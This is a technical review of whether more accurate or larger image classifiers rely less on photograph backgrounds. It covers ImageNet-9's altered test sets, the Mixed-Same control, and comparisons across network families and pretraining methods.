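# Whether higher ImageNet accuracy and scale reduce background reliance

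## How reliance on image backgrounds is measured

An image classifier is a program that names an object in a photograph. It learns from photographs that people have labelled, in which objects appear in typical surroundings, such as cars on roads, ducks on water and insects on leaves. Because the label "duck" does not mark which pixels are the duck, a classifier can learn to recognise the bird partly by the water, and it may then fail when the bird appears somewhere else. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a car that a model may classify correctly on its road but incorrectly when the same car is pasted onto clouds.

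Background reliance is how far a model's answer depends on the image outside the labelled object. There are arguments for and against expecting it to shrink as classifiers become more accurate, larger, or better supplied with training images. A model that recognises ducks well has less need of the water around them, but the water carries information about the label, and training for accuracy rewards using any such information. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) concluded that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less, but it also found, in the same experiments, that these models were better at naming the class from the background alone. Both findings can be true because they rest on different measurements.

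### ImageNet accuracy and the models it ranks

ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs that researchers most often use to compare classifiers. Its usual version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (*Growing to See*, 2026). ImageNet accuracy is the share of validation images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches the label. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many studies use as a reference point, reaches 77.6% in Xiao and colleagues' table. Models trained on ImageNet alone have since reached 86.0% (*ViT-5*, 2026). *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% with much larger training collections.

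ImageNet accuracy measures only how often a model's answers are correct. The validation photographs contain the same kinds of backgrounds as the training photographs, such as roads and ponds, so a model that identifies a duck by the pond is still marked correct.

These comparisons mostly involve two kinds of network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, computes each feature from a small neighbourhood of pixels. That neighbourhood widens from layer to layer but stays centred on the same spot, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains, so only the later layers can combine an object with things far away from it. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers.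 In every layer, an operation called self-attention then combines each patch with all the others, so a patch of duck can mix with a patch of pond from the first layer on. Both kinds of network can use the whole image by the time they answer, and training determines how much weight distant pixels get, so this difference doesn't mean that transformers must rely on backgrounds more.

A difference in background reliance between transformers and convolutional networks could also come from their training data, because the transformers in a published comparison may have been trained on far more images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet alone, without strong measures against overfitting, the transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. They caught up or pulled ahead after training on 14 million to 300 million images. Transformers no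 longer have this disadvantage. In *ViT-5*, a transformer reaches 86.0%, and the best convolutional network in the same comparison reaches 85.5%.

Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before the model is adapted to the task being tested. In supervised pretraining, every image has a class label. For example, the in-house dataset JFT, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used, has 303 million images in 18,000 classes. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, and the model learns from tasks built from the images themselves, such as matching two views of one photograph. Caption-matched pretraining uses images paired with text that describes them. CLIP, the best-known family of this kind, learns to give an image and its caption similar numerical descriptions. It can then classify an image without further training by comparing it with each class name and picking the closest. *Robustness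 of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that one CLIP model gets 68.38% on ImageNet this way.

Most other pretrained models need a further step to map their outputs to the test's classes. Fine-tuning replaces the final layer and continues training the network on the new task. Training a linear head keeps the network's weights fixed and fits only a simple classifier on its outputs. *Growing to See* describes training seven such heads at different learning rates and keeping the best.

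Measured reliance on backgrounds can depend on whether the network is fine-tuned or only a linear head is trained on its outputs. Fine-tuning can change what the network extracts from an image, while a linear head can only reweight what is already there. A head trained on ordinary photographs will still use background information, such as the presence of a pond, if the network's outputs contain it. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), for instance, trains the head on unaltered images and then tests it, without retraining, on images with swapped backgrounds, so the result reflects both the network and the head.

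Supervised, caption-trained and self-supervised models reach similar ImageNet accuracy. With linear heads, *DINOv3* (2025) lists 89.5% for the best supervised model (under a slightly different protocol), 89.3% for the best caption-trained model and 88.4% for its own self-supervised model. We can't tell from these scores whether the three models use backgrounds differently.

### Building ImageNet-9

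Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to vary the object and the background separately. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to merge ImageNet classes with a common ancestor into nine broader classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. These cover 370 of the 1,000 original classes, ranging from 16 for fish to 116 for dog.

The researchers merged the original classes because too few images had bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators had drawn around objects. They needed these boxes to separate objects from backgrounds, and they used only images with exactly one. For the versions that need a proper cut-out, they also required that the standard crop leave more than half of the box in view. They ended up with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class, or 4,050 test images in all.

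A rectangle around an object such as a duck also contains a lot of background, so the researchers outlined the object with GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates which pixels belong to it. Because GrabCut makes mistakes, they checked the test set by hand and removed cut-outs that kept much of the background or missed the object.

To get a background without its object, they took the largest rectangular strip outside the box, repeated it until it covered the whole image, and filled the hole with that tiled pattern. It looks crude, and they chose it on purpose. A neural network that fills holes realistically might have learned that flowers tend to have insects on them, and would then paint back the very thing the researchers wanted gone. They also dropped images whose box covered more than 90% of the picture, and test images in which a second, unboxed member of the class remained. (The size of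 the filled patch can still give away a little about the class.)

The original images and seven altered versions make up the set:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Tiled background in its place | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline, so the shape remains | Unchanged |
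| Only-FG | Cut-out | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Cut-out | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut-out | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut-out | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

The three Mixed versions take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T, including the tiled areas. The background always comes from a wrong class in Mixed-Next and carries no information about the label in Mixed-Rand.

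A model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes can take a test with fewer, broader classes, such as ImageNet-9, without retraining if its predictions are mapped to those classes. In a similar test with eight object labels, Li adds up the probabilities the model gives to all the ImageNet classes under each label and picks the label with the largest total. ImageNet-9 is still in use, and *DECAF* (You, 2026) tested 72 models on it.

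### Why Mixed-Same is the control

The drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand can reflect more than background reliance, because Mixed-Rand images differ from the original photographs in more than the class of the background. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues report 96.2% accuracy on Original and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a drop of 19.9 points. In a Mixed-Rand image, the cut-out object has rough edges and sometimes a rim of its old surroundings, and GrabCut may have removed part of it, such as a leg. The new background has a tiled patch in it, and its lighting no longer matches the object's. Any of these flaws could cause the model to misclassify the image.

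Mixed-Same images go through the same cutting and pasting and pick up the same kinds of defect. What separates them from Mixed-Rand images is the class that the background comes from. The background gap is therefore

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

ResNet-50 scores 82.3% on Mixed-Same, so its gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points. The other 96.2 − 82.3 = 13.9 points are lost while the background still comes from the same class. Out of 4,050 test images, the change of class accounts for a net loss of about 240 correct classifications, and everything else accounts for about 560. Treating the full 19.9 points as the effect of a wrong-class background overstates that effect more than threefold.

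One training run in the same study suggests that the subtraction works. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, in which the background never predicted the label, and it scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. The same kind of network, trained on the same number of unaltered images, scored 73.8% and 53.6%. Training on Mixed-Rand thus removed the gap, but some gap should have remained if the paste marks in Mixed-Rand were worse than those in Mixed-Same.

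The 13.9 points are harder to interpret because they combine the damage from cutting and pasting with the effect of swapping one background for another of the same class. These classes are broad. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a duck pasted onto a forest background can still count as Mixed-Same. A model that associates ducks with ponds, rather than birds in general with the outdoors, could therefore lose accuracy on Mixed-Same without widening its background gap. The gap measures reliance on the background's coarse class, so it probably understates total reliance on backgrounds.

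A stricter control would paste each object back onto its own background, which tests the effect of pasting without changing the background. Li does this and excludes any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 images changes by more than 8. Of the 20 classifiers tested, 18 passed on one set of photographs and 14 on another, so pasting alone can have little effect on accuracy. These results don't establish that the background accounts for most of ResNet-50's 13.9 points, because Li's outlines came with the photographs rather than from GrabCut, and the net change in correct answers can hide errors that cancel out. ImageNet-9 has no paste-back version that would settle the matter.

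### Three meanings of reliance

"Reliance" can refer to at least three properties of a model, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Only-BG-T tests whether a model can classify an image from its background alone, for example by answering "bird" when the duck has been removed from a pond scene. Guessing gives about 11% accuracy. High accuracy on this test shows that the model has learned to associate ponds with birds, but not whether that association affects its answer when the duck is visible.

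A wrong background can also change the classifier's answer even when the object is present. The background gap measures this effect on average, over randomly drawn backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also tested the worst case and found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. The most effective insect backgrounds made it label up to 52% of non-insects as insects. A deliberately chosen background can therefore still fool a model with a modest gap.

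Finally, a model may need the background to classify an image correctly. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers counted the images that a network classified correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly once the object was placed on a random background. For a network trained on the unaltered images of ImageNet-9, this was about 35% of the test set. That figure may overstate the need for the background because it doesn't control for the effects of pasting. The same network's accuracy falls from 86% on the originals to 74% on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class, so a fair part of the 35% may have nothing to do with a missing cue. A random background can also lead the model to a wrong class, so some errors may come from misleading evidence rather than the loss of useful evidence.

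A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. ResNet-50 has a smaller background gap than MobileNetV3, a smaller and less accurate network also trained on ImageNet (6.0 points compared with 13.6), but its background-only accuracy is higher (17.8% compared with 15.7%). It is better at identifying the class from the background alone, yet it loses less accuracy when an object appears without its usual background. The gap is the more relevant measure for anyone concerned about objects in unusual settings.

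### When using the background is reasonable

A road is evidence for a car, and people use it as evidence. The review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reports that people recognise a car more easily on a road than on a lake, and that some objects nobody could identify in isolation become easy to identify in their scene.

Seeing the whole scene helps people recognize small objects much more than large ones. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed people photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to type a name for a marked object. Some saw the whole scene, and others saw only the rectangle around the object. For the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels across in a 1,024 by 1,280 image, accuracy was 4.7 times as high with the full scene as with the rectangle alone, compared with 1.1 times as high for the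 largest objects.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds also lowers human accuracy. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that people identified the largest objects with 88.7% accuracy in the original scene, 70.7% after the object was pasted onto a matching scene and 59.0% on a mismatched one. Accuracy was 77.4% with the surroundings cropped away, so people did worse with a pasted matching scene than with almost no scene. As with ResNet-50, pasting reduced accuracy more than the mismatch did. The sizes of the losses aren't comparable, because these people saw the images only briefly and answered in their own words.

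Blur has a similar effect to small size. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) reviews work in which brain responses to degraded objects resembled responses to clear ones only when the scene fit the object. Markov and Võ's own experiments tested finer judgements, such as how far open a laptop was. A mismatched scene made errors slightly larger, but a matching scene gave no clear benefit over a neutral one.

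Xiao and colleagues suspect that classifiers rely on backgrounds more than people do on ImageNet, where most objects are easy to see. They may well be right, though they tested no people. A gap of zero may not be the right goal, either. Their network trained on Mixed-Rand has almost no gap, but it classifies 73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 86% for a network trained the ordinary way on the same number of images.

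## Background swaps across ImageNet-trained architectures

### Where the claim comes from

The claim that more accurate classifiers depend less on backgrounds goes back to Xiao and colleagues' comparison of five published networks on ImageNet-9. In order of ImageNet accuracy, from 67.9% to 80.0%, the networks had background gaps of 13.6, 11.9, 6.0, 8.7 and 7.8 points.

The two least accurate networks have the two largest gaps, but the gap doesn't fall steadily as accuracy rises. It drops by 5.9 points between EfficientNet-B0, at 77.2% on ImageNet, and ResNet-50, at 77.6%, which is about as much as it drops over the whole range. A 0.4-point difference in accuracy can hardly explain that, so the cause is probably something else about the two networks or their training. The gap gets no smaller above ResNet-50. Wide-ResNet-50x2, a variant with wider layers, reaches 78.5% and has a gap of 8.7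 points.

Five networks is also a small sample. The rank correlation between accuracy and gap is −0.7, where −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every step up in accuracy. If accuracy and gap were unrelated, a sample of five networks would still show a correlation at least this negative about 12% of the time.

In a better comparison from the same study, Xiao and colleagues trained five networks themselves, with the same settings, on all the ImageNet images that belong to the nine classes. As accuracy on the unaltered test images rose from 86.7% to 97.6%, the gap fell almost steadily, from 22.0 to 17.3, 14.3, 12.6 and 13.0 points. Differences in training data can't explain this fall.

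Whether ResNet-50 or its wider variant has the smaller gap depends on the training data. The wider network's gap is smaller when both train on the nine classes (12.6 points against 14.3) but larger when both train on all of ImageNet (8.7 against 6.0). ResNet-50's gap can also differ widely at nearly the same accuracy. It classifies 96.3% of the unaltered test images correctly after training on the nine classes, with a gap of 14.3 points, and 96.2% after training on ImageNet, with a gap of 6.0. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but left it as an open question.

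### What the abstract leaves out

Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that more accurate models "tend to depend on backgrounds less". In their introduction, they add that these models "simultaneously exploit background correlations more" and are more robust to changes in background.

In order of ImageNet accuracy, the five published networks correctly classify 15.7%, 11.9%, 17.8%, 20.7% and 20.6% of the images with the object removed. For the five networks trained on the nine classes, the figure rises from 41.5% to 45.7%. Xiao and colleagues also fitted a line to each version of the test set. Accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy on every version, but more slowly on the background-only images than on the three versions with pasted objects.

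They suggest that the rise may occur because classifiers need background information to reach their reported accuracy, or because something in the training method or network design favours background features. A general improvement in recognising visual patterns could also explain it. A network that improves in this way will recognise ponds better too, but it can still base its answer on the duck when one is present.

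EfficientNet-B0 scores 11.9% on background-only images, barely better than guessing, but it loses 11.9 points when the background comes from a random class, nearly twice ResNet-50's loss. Its background-only score may be low partly because these networks choose among 1,000 classes, 630 of which lie outside the nine groups. The network may respond to an empty pond scene by naming an object that ImageNet-9 doesn't include, which counts as wrong even if it has learned to associate ponds with birds.

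### Thirteen networks with more pretraining

All of these networks are small by later standards. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested 13 larger or newer ones on ImageNet-9. All 13 were pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-21k, the fuller ImageNet collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000.

The 13 networks come from four families. BiT networks are enlarged ResNets, and a name such as R50x3 means 50 layers, each three times the normal width. ConvNeXt is a later convolutional family that uses the training recipe and many design choices of transformers, but not self-attention. ViT is the plain vision transformer, and Swin is a transformer that applies self-attention within small windows of the image. The table below gives each network's number of parameters (the values adjusted in training),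 which is the usual measure of its size.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 25 | 76.2% | 7.0 |
| BiT-R101x1 | 44 | 75.2% | 6.1 |
| BiT-R50x3 | 217 | 80.2% | 4.9 |
| BiT-R152x2 | 232 | 75.1% | 5.0 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 387 | 76.7% | 4.5 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 | 75.3% | 5.8 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 86.5% | 4.5 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 88.5% | 4.5 |
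| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 88.0% | 4.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 90.1% | 4.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 90.4% | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 91.6% | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 92.3% | 2.9 |

Model size makes little difference to the gap within most of these families. With 4,050 test images, sampling error alone could shift each gap by roughly half a point to a point, and the changes within ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin are no bigger than that. BiT is the only family in which a larger network has a clearly smaller gap, and only among the smaller models, where tripling the width of the 50-layer network reduces the gap from 7.0 to 4.9 points. BiT-R152x4 has four times as many parameters as BiT-R152x2 but a slightly larger gap.

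Some of the narrowing within BiT isn't an improvement either. BiT-R101x3's gap is 2.5 points smaller than BiT-R50x1's, but it scores only half a point higher on Mixed-Rand and 2.0 points lower on Mixed-Same, where the background fits the object. Swin-L scores about two points higher than Swin-B on both versions, so it classifies more objects correctly on wrong backgrounds even though its gap is about the same.

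Comparing sizes across families is even less informative. ConvNeXt-B has less than a tenth of the parameters of BiT-R152x4 and a much smaller gap. Pinto and colleagues argue that parameter count is a poor measure of what a network can do, citing two versions of ViT-L, one that cuts images into 32-pixel patches and one that uses 16-pixel patches. The two have almost the same number of parameters (307 and 305 million), but the one with smaller patches does about four times as much computation per image.

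Higher accuracy doesn't consistently go with a smaller gap either. With the image preparation recommended for each model, ViT-B/16 gets 77.9% on ImageNet and Swin-L gets 86.0%, but their gaps are almost equal. ConvNeXt does have the highest accuracy and the smallest gaps, and much of the overall trend across the 13 networks comes from the contrast between ConvNeXt and BiT.

The gaps in the table may not reflect BiT's best performance, because Pinto and colleagues prepared all images in the same standard way, resizing them and cropping them to the centre. When they switched to the recommended preparation, BiT-R152x4's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 84.5%, while the other families changed little.

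### Self-attention as the explanation

ConvNeXt has no self-attention, yet its gaps are smaller than those of every transformer in the comparison. This counts against an explanation researchers had often given for transformers' robustness, that self-attention helps a network tell the object from its setting by relating all parts of the image. Self-attention might still help in some designs, but a network can reach a small gap without it.

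Pinto and colleagues also tested the idea more directly, using images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, and they fine-tuned each network to tell the two combinations apart, which it could do from either half alone. When they randomised the photograph at test time, accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 100%, but when they randomised the digit, it fell to between 48% and 53%, which is about chance. The transformers could have combined the digit with the photograph from the first layer on, but like the convolutional networks they learned the digit, which was easier, and almost ignored the photograph. Networks could similarly learn a background that is easier to recognise than the object and almost ignore the object, though the choice is rarely so clear in real photographs.

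In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with RepLKNet, a convolutional network whose filters cover up to 31 by 31 positions instead of the usual 3 by 3. They compared a BiT network, a ViT and a RepLKNet with similar ImageNet accuracy, although the ViT is much larger than the RepLKNet. The gaps were 4.6 points for BiT, 6.8 for ViT and 4.1 for RepLKNet, so the gaps of networks with similar accuracy can still differ by more than two points.

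Their ViT result doesn't match the earlier one. Both studies tested ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but their gap is 6.8 points where Pinto and colleagues measured 4.0, and their accuracy on Mixed-Rand is 81.7% instead of 90.1%. The BiT network that both studies tested had almost the same gap in each (4.6 and 4.5 points). The two groups may have used different trained copies of ViT-L/16 or prepared the images differently. Either way, the 2.8-point discrepancy is larger than most of the differences between families in the table, so combining gaps from different papers into one trend is risky.

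### ImageNet-BG

ImageNet-9 covers nine broad classes and relies on rough cut-outs. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) built a larger test from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. They pasted the objects onto scene photographs from SUN397, texture images, and white, black and random-noise backgrounds. The set has 434,121 images, including the unaltered originals, and keeps ImageNet's fine-grained classes.

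Many ImageNet classes are hard for any classifier to recognise as cut-outs, such as a seat belt without the car or a neck brace without the person. Human annotators therefore rated how well each class works as a cut-out, based on its detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness. Average accuracy on maypoles, which got one of the lowest ratings, falls from 98.4% in the original photographs to 10.2% for cut-outs on real backgrounds.

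Piekarek and Szyc tested 13 published networks. The table gives their accuracy over all classes, with the drop from original photographs to real backgrounds.

| Network | Original photographs | Real backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 75.3% | 9.5 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.5% | 72.8% | 11.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 84.3% | 72.3% | 12.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 83.6% | 70.8% | 12.9 |
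| EfficientNet-B3 | 82.8% | 68.4% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L | 81.8% | 63.8% | 18.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 66.4% | 14.2 |
| Inception V3 | 79.0% | 63.7% | 15.3 |
| RegNetY-800MF | 78.5% | 59.2% | 19.3 |
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 60.2% | 16.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.8% | 51.5% | 24.3 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 74.5% | 57.7% | 16.8 |
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 32.7% | 25.4 |

Accuracy predicts the drop well. The four most accurate networks have the four smallest drops, in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 13 networks is −0.89. On the classes with the best ratings, the drops are smaller (4.9 points for ConvNeXt-L) and the pattern is much the same.

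There are exceptions. ViT-L is 5.5 points more accurate than VGG-19 but loses more when backgrounds are swapped. MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 differ by 1.3 points in accuracy but by 7.5 points in their drops. ViT-L is also a very large network, yet MaxViT-T, the "tiny" member of a family that mixes convolution with attention, does far better. Across families, then, larger networks don't reliably have smaller drops.

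ImageNet-BG's results include no control like Mixed-Same for the effects of cutting out objects. A more accurate network may therefore have a smaller drop because it is better at recognising imperfect cut-outs, rather than because it relies less on the background.

The plain backgrounds allow a rough check, because the objects on them are cut out in the same way as those placed on real scenes. Subtracting accuracy on real backgrounds from accuracy on plain and other abstract ones gives the extra accuracy lost to a real but unrelated scene. This loss is 4.2 points for ConvNeXt-L, 3.1 for ResNet-152, 6.6 for ViT-L and 9.4 for MobileNetV3, and its rank correlation with accuracy is only about −0.5. This suggests that a good part of the −0.89 comes from how well the networks handle cut-outs, but the check is not a proper control, because a plain or noisy background may also confuse a classifier.

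Changing the background improves accuracy for some objects. In Piekarek and Szyc's results for selected networks, accuracy on typewriter keyboards rises from 54.2% in the original photographs to 74.3% on real backgrounds. Accuracy also rises for cartons and coffee mugs. The original photographs may contain other ImageNet objects that compete for the label, such as a desk around the keyboard. When average accuracy drops, gains on classes like these therefore partly offset the losses on classes that networks recognize better in their original surroundings.

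### The worst background and a hard one

All these figures are averages over many backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found a misleading background for 87.5% of objects, which is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether a classifier can be made to fail. No one seems to have repeated the search on classifiers of different accuracy to see whether that share falls as accuracy rises, as one would expect.

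Xiao and colleagues' examples of this search come from a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes. That network has a gap of 14.3 points, compared with 6.0 for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, so the same search on the ImageNet-trained network might well find fewer such objects. The drop could be small, though, because the search needs only one successful background per object. Suppose each background has a 0.1% chance of misleading the classifier, independently of the others. Over 2,000 backgrounds, at least one will succeed for 86% of objects. Halving the chance to 0.05% still leaves 63%. Real backgrounds aren't independent, and Xiao and colleagues found that most insect backgrounds rarely mislead the classifier while a few often do. But this is still how a classifier with a small average gap can have a very high worst-case figure, and why that figure depends on how many backgrounds the researchers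 try.

The closest existing test is Li's, which uses the same hard combination of objects and backgrounds for all classifiers. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background and paired each object with a different background, which can be done in 40,320 ways. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest assignment, which puts airplanes on buildings, trucks on the sea and cats on grass. Another 20 classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 67.6% to 88.9%, were then tested on new photographs combined in the same way. The test compares this assignment with random assignments of the same backgrounds to the same objects, so both sets of images involve the same amount of cutting and pasting.

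The 14 classifiers that passed Li's paste-back check on the new photographs averaged 50.3% accuracy on the random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy dropped more. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the size of the drop was −0.80 on the new photographs and −0.91 on the original set. VGG-16, which scores 73.4% on ImageNet, dropped 11.5 points, and EVA Giant, which scores 88.9%, dropped 4.6.

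This is the best evidence from published models that accuracy and resistance to misleading backgrounds are correlated, since it covers many classifiers and controls for pasting, but it is narrow. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea produce most of the loss, and without those objects and backgrounds the average loss is about 3 points. Li also chose to compute the correlation only after seeing the results. Classifiers of equal accuracy can still differ. Two that score 82.6% on ImageNet lost 7.7 and 3.2 points on the new photographs, although the uncertainty ranges of the two losses overlap.

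### What published models cannot show

Developers can only raise a classifier's accuracy by changing its architecture, size, training images or training recipe, and any of these changes can affect background reliance directly. A correlation across published models therefore doesn't establish that raising a classifier's accuracy will reduce its background reliance.

In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) trained the same transformer, ViT-B, on ImageNet with different kinds of augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images to give the network more variety. It reached 69.5% with basic cropping, flipping and colour changes, and 81.9% with a stronger set of alterations that included blends of two images. This 12.4-point difference from augmentation alone is about as large as the whole range of Xiao and colleagues' five published networks.

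Whether larger models score higher also depends on the training recipe. With basic augmentation, accuracy fell with size, from 71.9% for the small transformer to 69.5% for the base and 68.3% for the large. With stronger augmentation, the base model scored highest. Comparing published transformers of different sizes therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training if their recipes also differ.

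ForAug is an augmentation method that cuts out training objects and pastes them onto other backgrounds. Adding it to the basic recipe raised ViT-B's accuracy from 69.5% to 75.5%, and Nauen and colleagues report that it also reduced reliance on backgrounds. One change to the training produced both effects, but in a survey of published models the improved ViT-B would look like evidence that accuracy reduces background reliance. By contrast, the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Rand lost its background gap but became less accurate on ordinary photographs. Whether a survey finds a positive or a negative link therefore depends partly on which training recipes developers used.

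Network design can have a similar effect. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a transformer that learns to mask parts of the image. It reports a gap of 2.4 points for this model, smaller than the gaps for larger networks such as ViT-L and ResNet-152. In the same comparison, some transformers with self-supervised pretraining had larger gaps than networks trained on ImageNet alone.

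The effect of extra training data is also hard to isolate. In Li's test, the 15 classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1k lost an average of 7.2 points on the new photographs, compared with 4.6 for the five trained on additional data. But four of those five are more accurate than any of the 15, so the smaller loss could come from the additional images, from whatever else makes those four more accurate, or from both.

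## Background swaps across pretraining methods

Pretraining on more images could weaken or strengthen a network's reliance on backgrounds. A dataset of many millions of photographs probably includes ducks on lawns and in car parks, which should weaken the association the network learns between ducks and ponds. But most ducks in those photographs are still on water, and a network that learns to summarise whole images also learns features of the water.

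### DINOv2 and supervised networks

DINOv2 is a family of self-supervised transformers pretrained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, by Ananthu Aniraj and colleagues, compares DINOv2 on ImageNet-9 with networks trained on ImageNet-1k labels alone. The last two rows of the table show classifiers that start from DINOv2's ViT-B and add background masking.

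| Network | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, supervised | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 92.4% | 87.9% | 4.6 |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| PDiscoFormer, from DINOv2 ViT-B | 93.9% | 88.6% | 5.3 |
| Two-stage model, from DINOv2 ViT-B | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

Both plain DINOv2 networks have larger gaps than the supervised ResNet-152 and ViT-B. Aniraj and colleagues called this surprising and took it as a sign that such pretraining does not by itself make a network more robust to backgrounds.

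Ranking the networks by accuracy on Mixed-Rand gives a different order from ranking them by the gap. DINOv2's ViT-L classifies 90.2% of objects correctly on random backgrounds, compared with 89.4% for the supervised ViT-L and 87.4% for the supervised ResNet-152. It beats the ResNet by 2.8 points when the background is random and by 3.4 points when the background fits, so its gap is 0.6 points larger. Among these three networks, DINOv2's is still the best choice for classifying objects in unusual places, despite having a larger gap than the ResNet.

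The two ViT-Bs are closer. DINOv2's scores 0.7 points higher on Mixed-Same and 0.8 points lower on Mixed-Rand, a difference of about 30 of the 4,050 images in each case. Its gap is 1.4 points larger, which isn't far outside sampling error, so these results are weak evidence that DINOv2 relies on backgrounds more. They do count against the idea that a much larger pretraining collection greatly reduces the gap.

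### What happens after pretraining

The supervised networks learned ImageNet's classes from the start, while DINOv2 had to be adapted to them. Aniraj and colleagues say whether DINOv2 was frozen or fine-tuned for their results on smaller datasets, but not for ImageNet-9. They used published results or public weights where they could, so a reasonable guess is that the ImageNet-9 model was a frozen DINOv2 with a linear head.

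Fine-tuning a pretrained model instead of keeping it fixed can change how well it handles unfamiliar backgrounds. In the same paper's test with 200 bird species, fine-tuning DINOv2's ViT-B raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.2% to 91.6% but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds from 76.6% to 68.4%.

The two masking models show how much the gap can differ between classifiers that start from the same pretrained weights. PDiscoFormer learns which parts of the image belong to the object and gives the rest little weight, but it applies this mask near the end of the network, after self-attention has already mixed information from the object and background patches. The two-stage model uses one transformer to find the object's patches, then passes only those patches to a second transformer that classifies the image. The background can therefore affect the classification only through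 the choice of patches.

The three models built on DINOv2's ViT-B score between 93.1% and 93.9% on Mixed-Same and between 87.1% and 91.1% on Mixed-Rand. The gap between the two scores ranges from 2.4 to 6.0 points across the models. That range is more than twice the difference between the DINOv2 and supervised ViT-Bs. Aniraj and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of the second transformer, so the masking may not account for the whole reduction. Either way, the gap depends heavily on how researchers build and train the classifier after pretraining.

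### Different objectives on the same images

*LeVLJEPA* makes a cleaner comparison of three ways of learning from images and captions, keeping the network and the images the same and changing only the objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Every encoder (the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers) is a ViT-B/16. Each was trained on the same pool of about 92 million captioned images and processed 819 million samples, counting repeats.

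CLIP uses the first objective, InfoNCE, which trains a model to match each image in a batch to its caption from among all the captions in the batch, and each caption to its image. SigLIP instead classifies each possible image-caption pair separately as matching or not. LeVLJEPA, the paper's new method, predicts the caption's numerical representation from the image's and vice versa, without using mismatched pairs. An added term keeps the representations spread out. Without some such safeguard, a model could make its predictions easy by giving every image nearly the same representation.

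The researchers then kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear head on unaltered ImageNet-9 images and tested it on the altered ones. The background gaps in this table are differences between the paper's scores.

| Objective | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

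The new method, LeVLJEPA, has the highest accuracy on all three versions. *LeVLJEPA* measures robustness by the drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand. The drop is 17.2 points for the new method, 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for InfoNCE, and the paper concludes that the new method is less sensitive to background.

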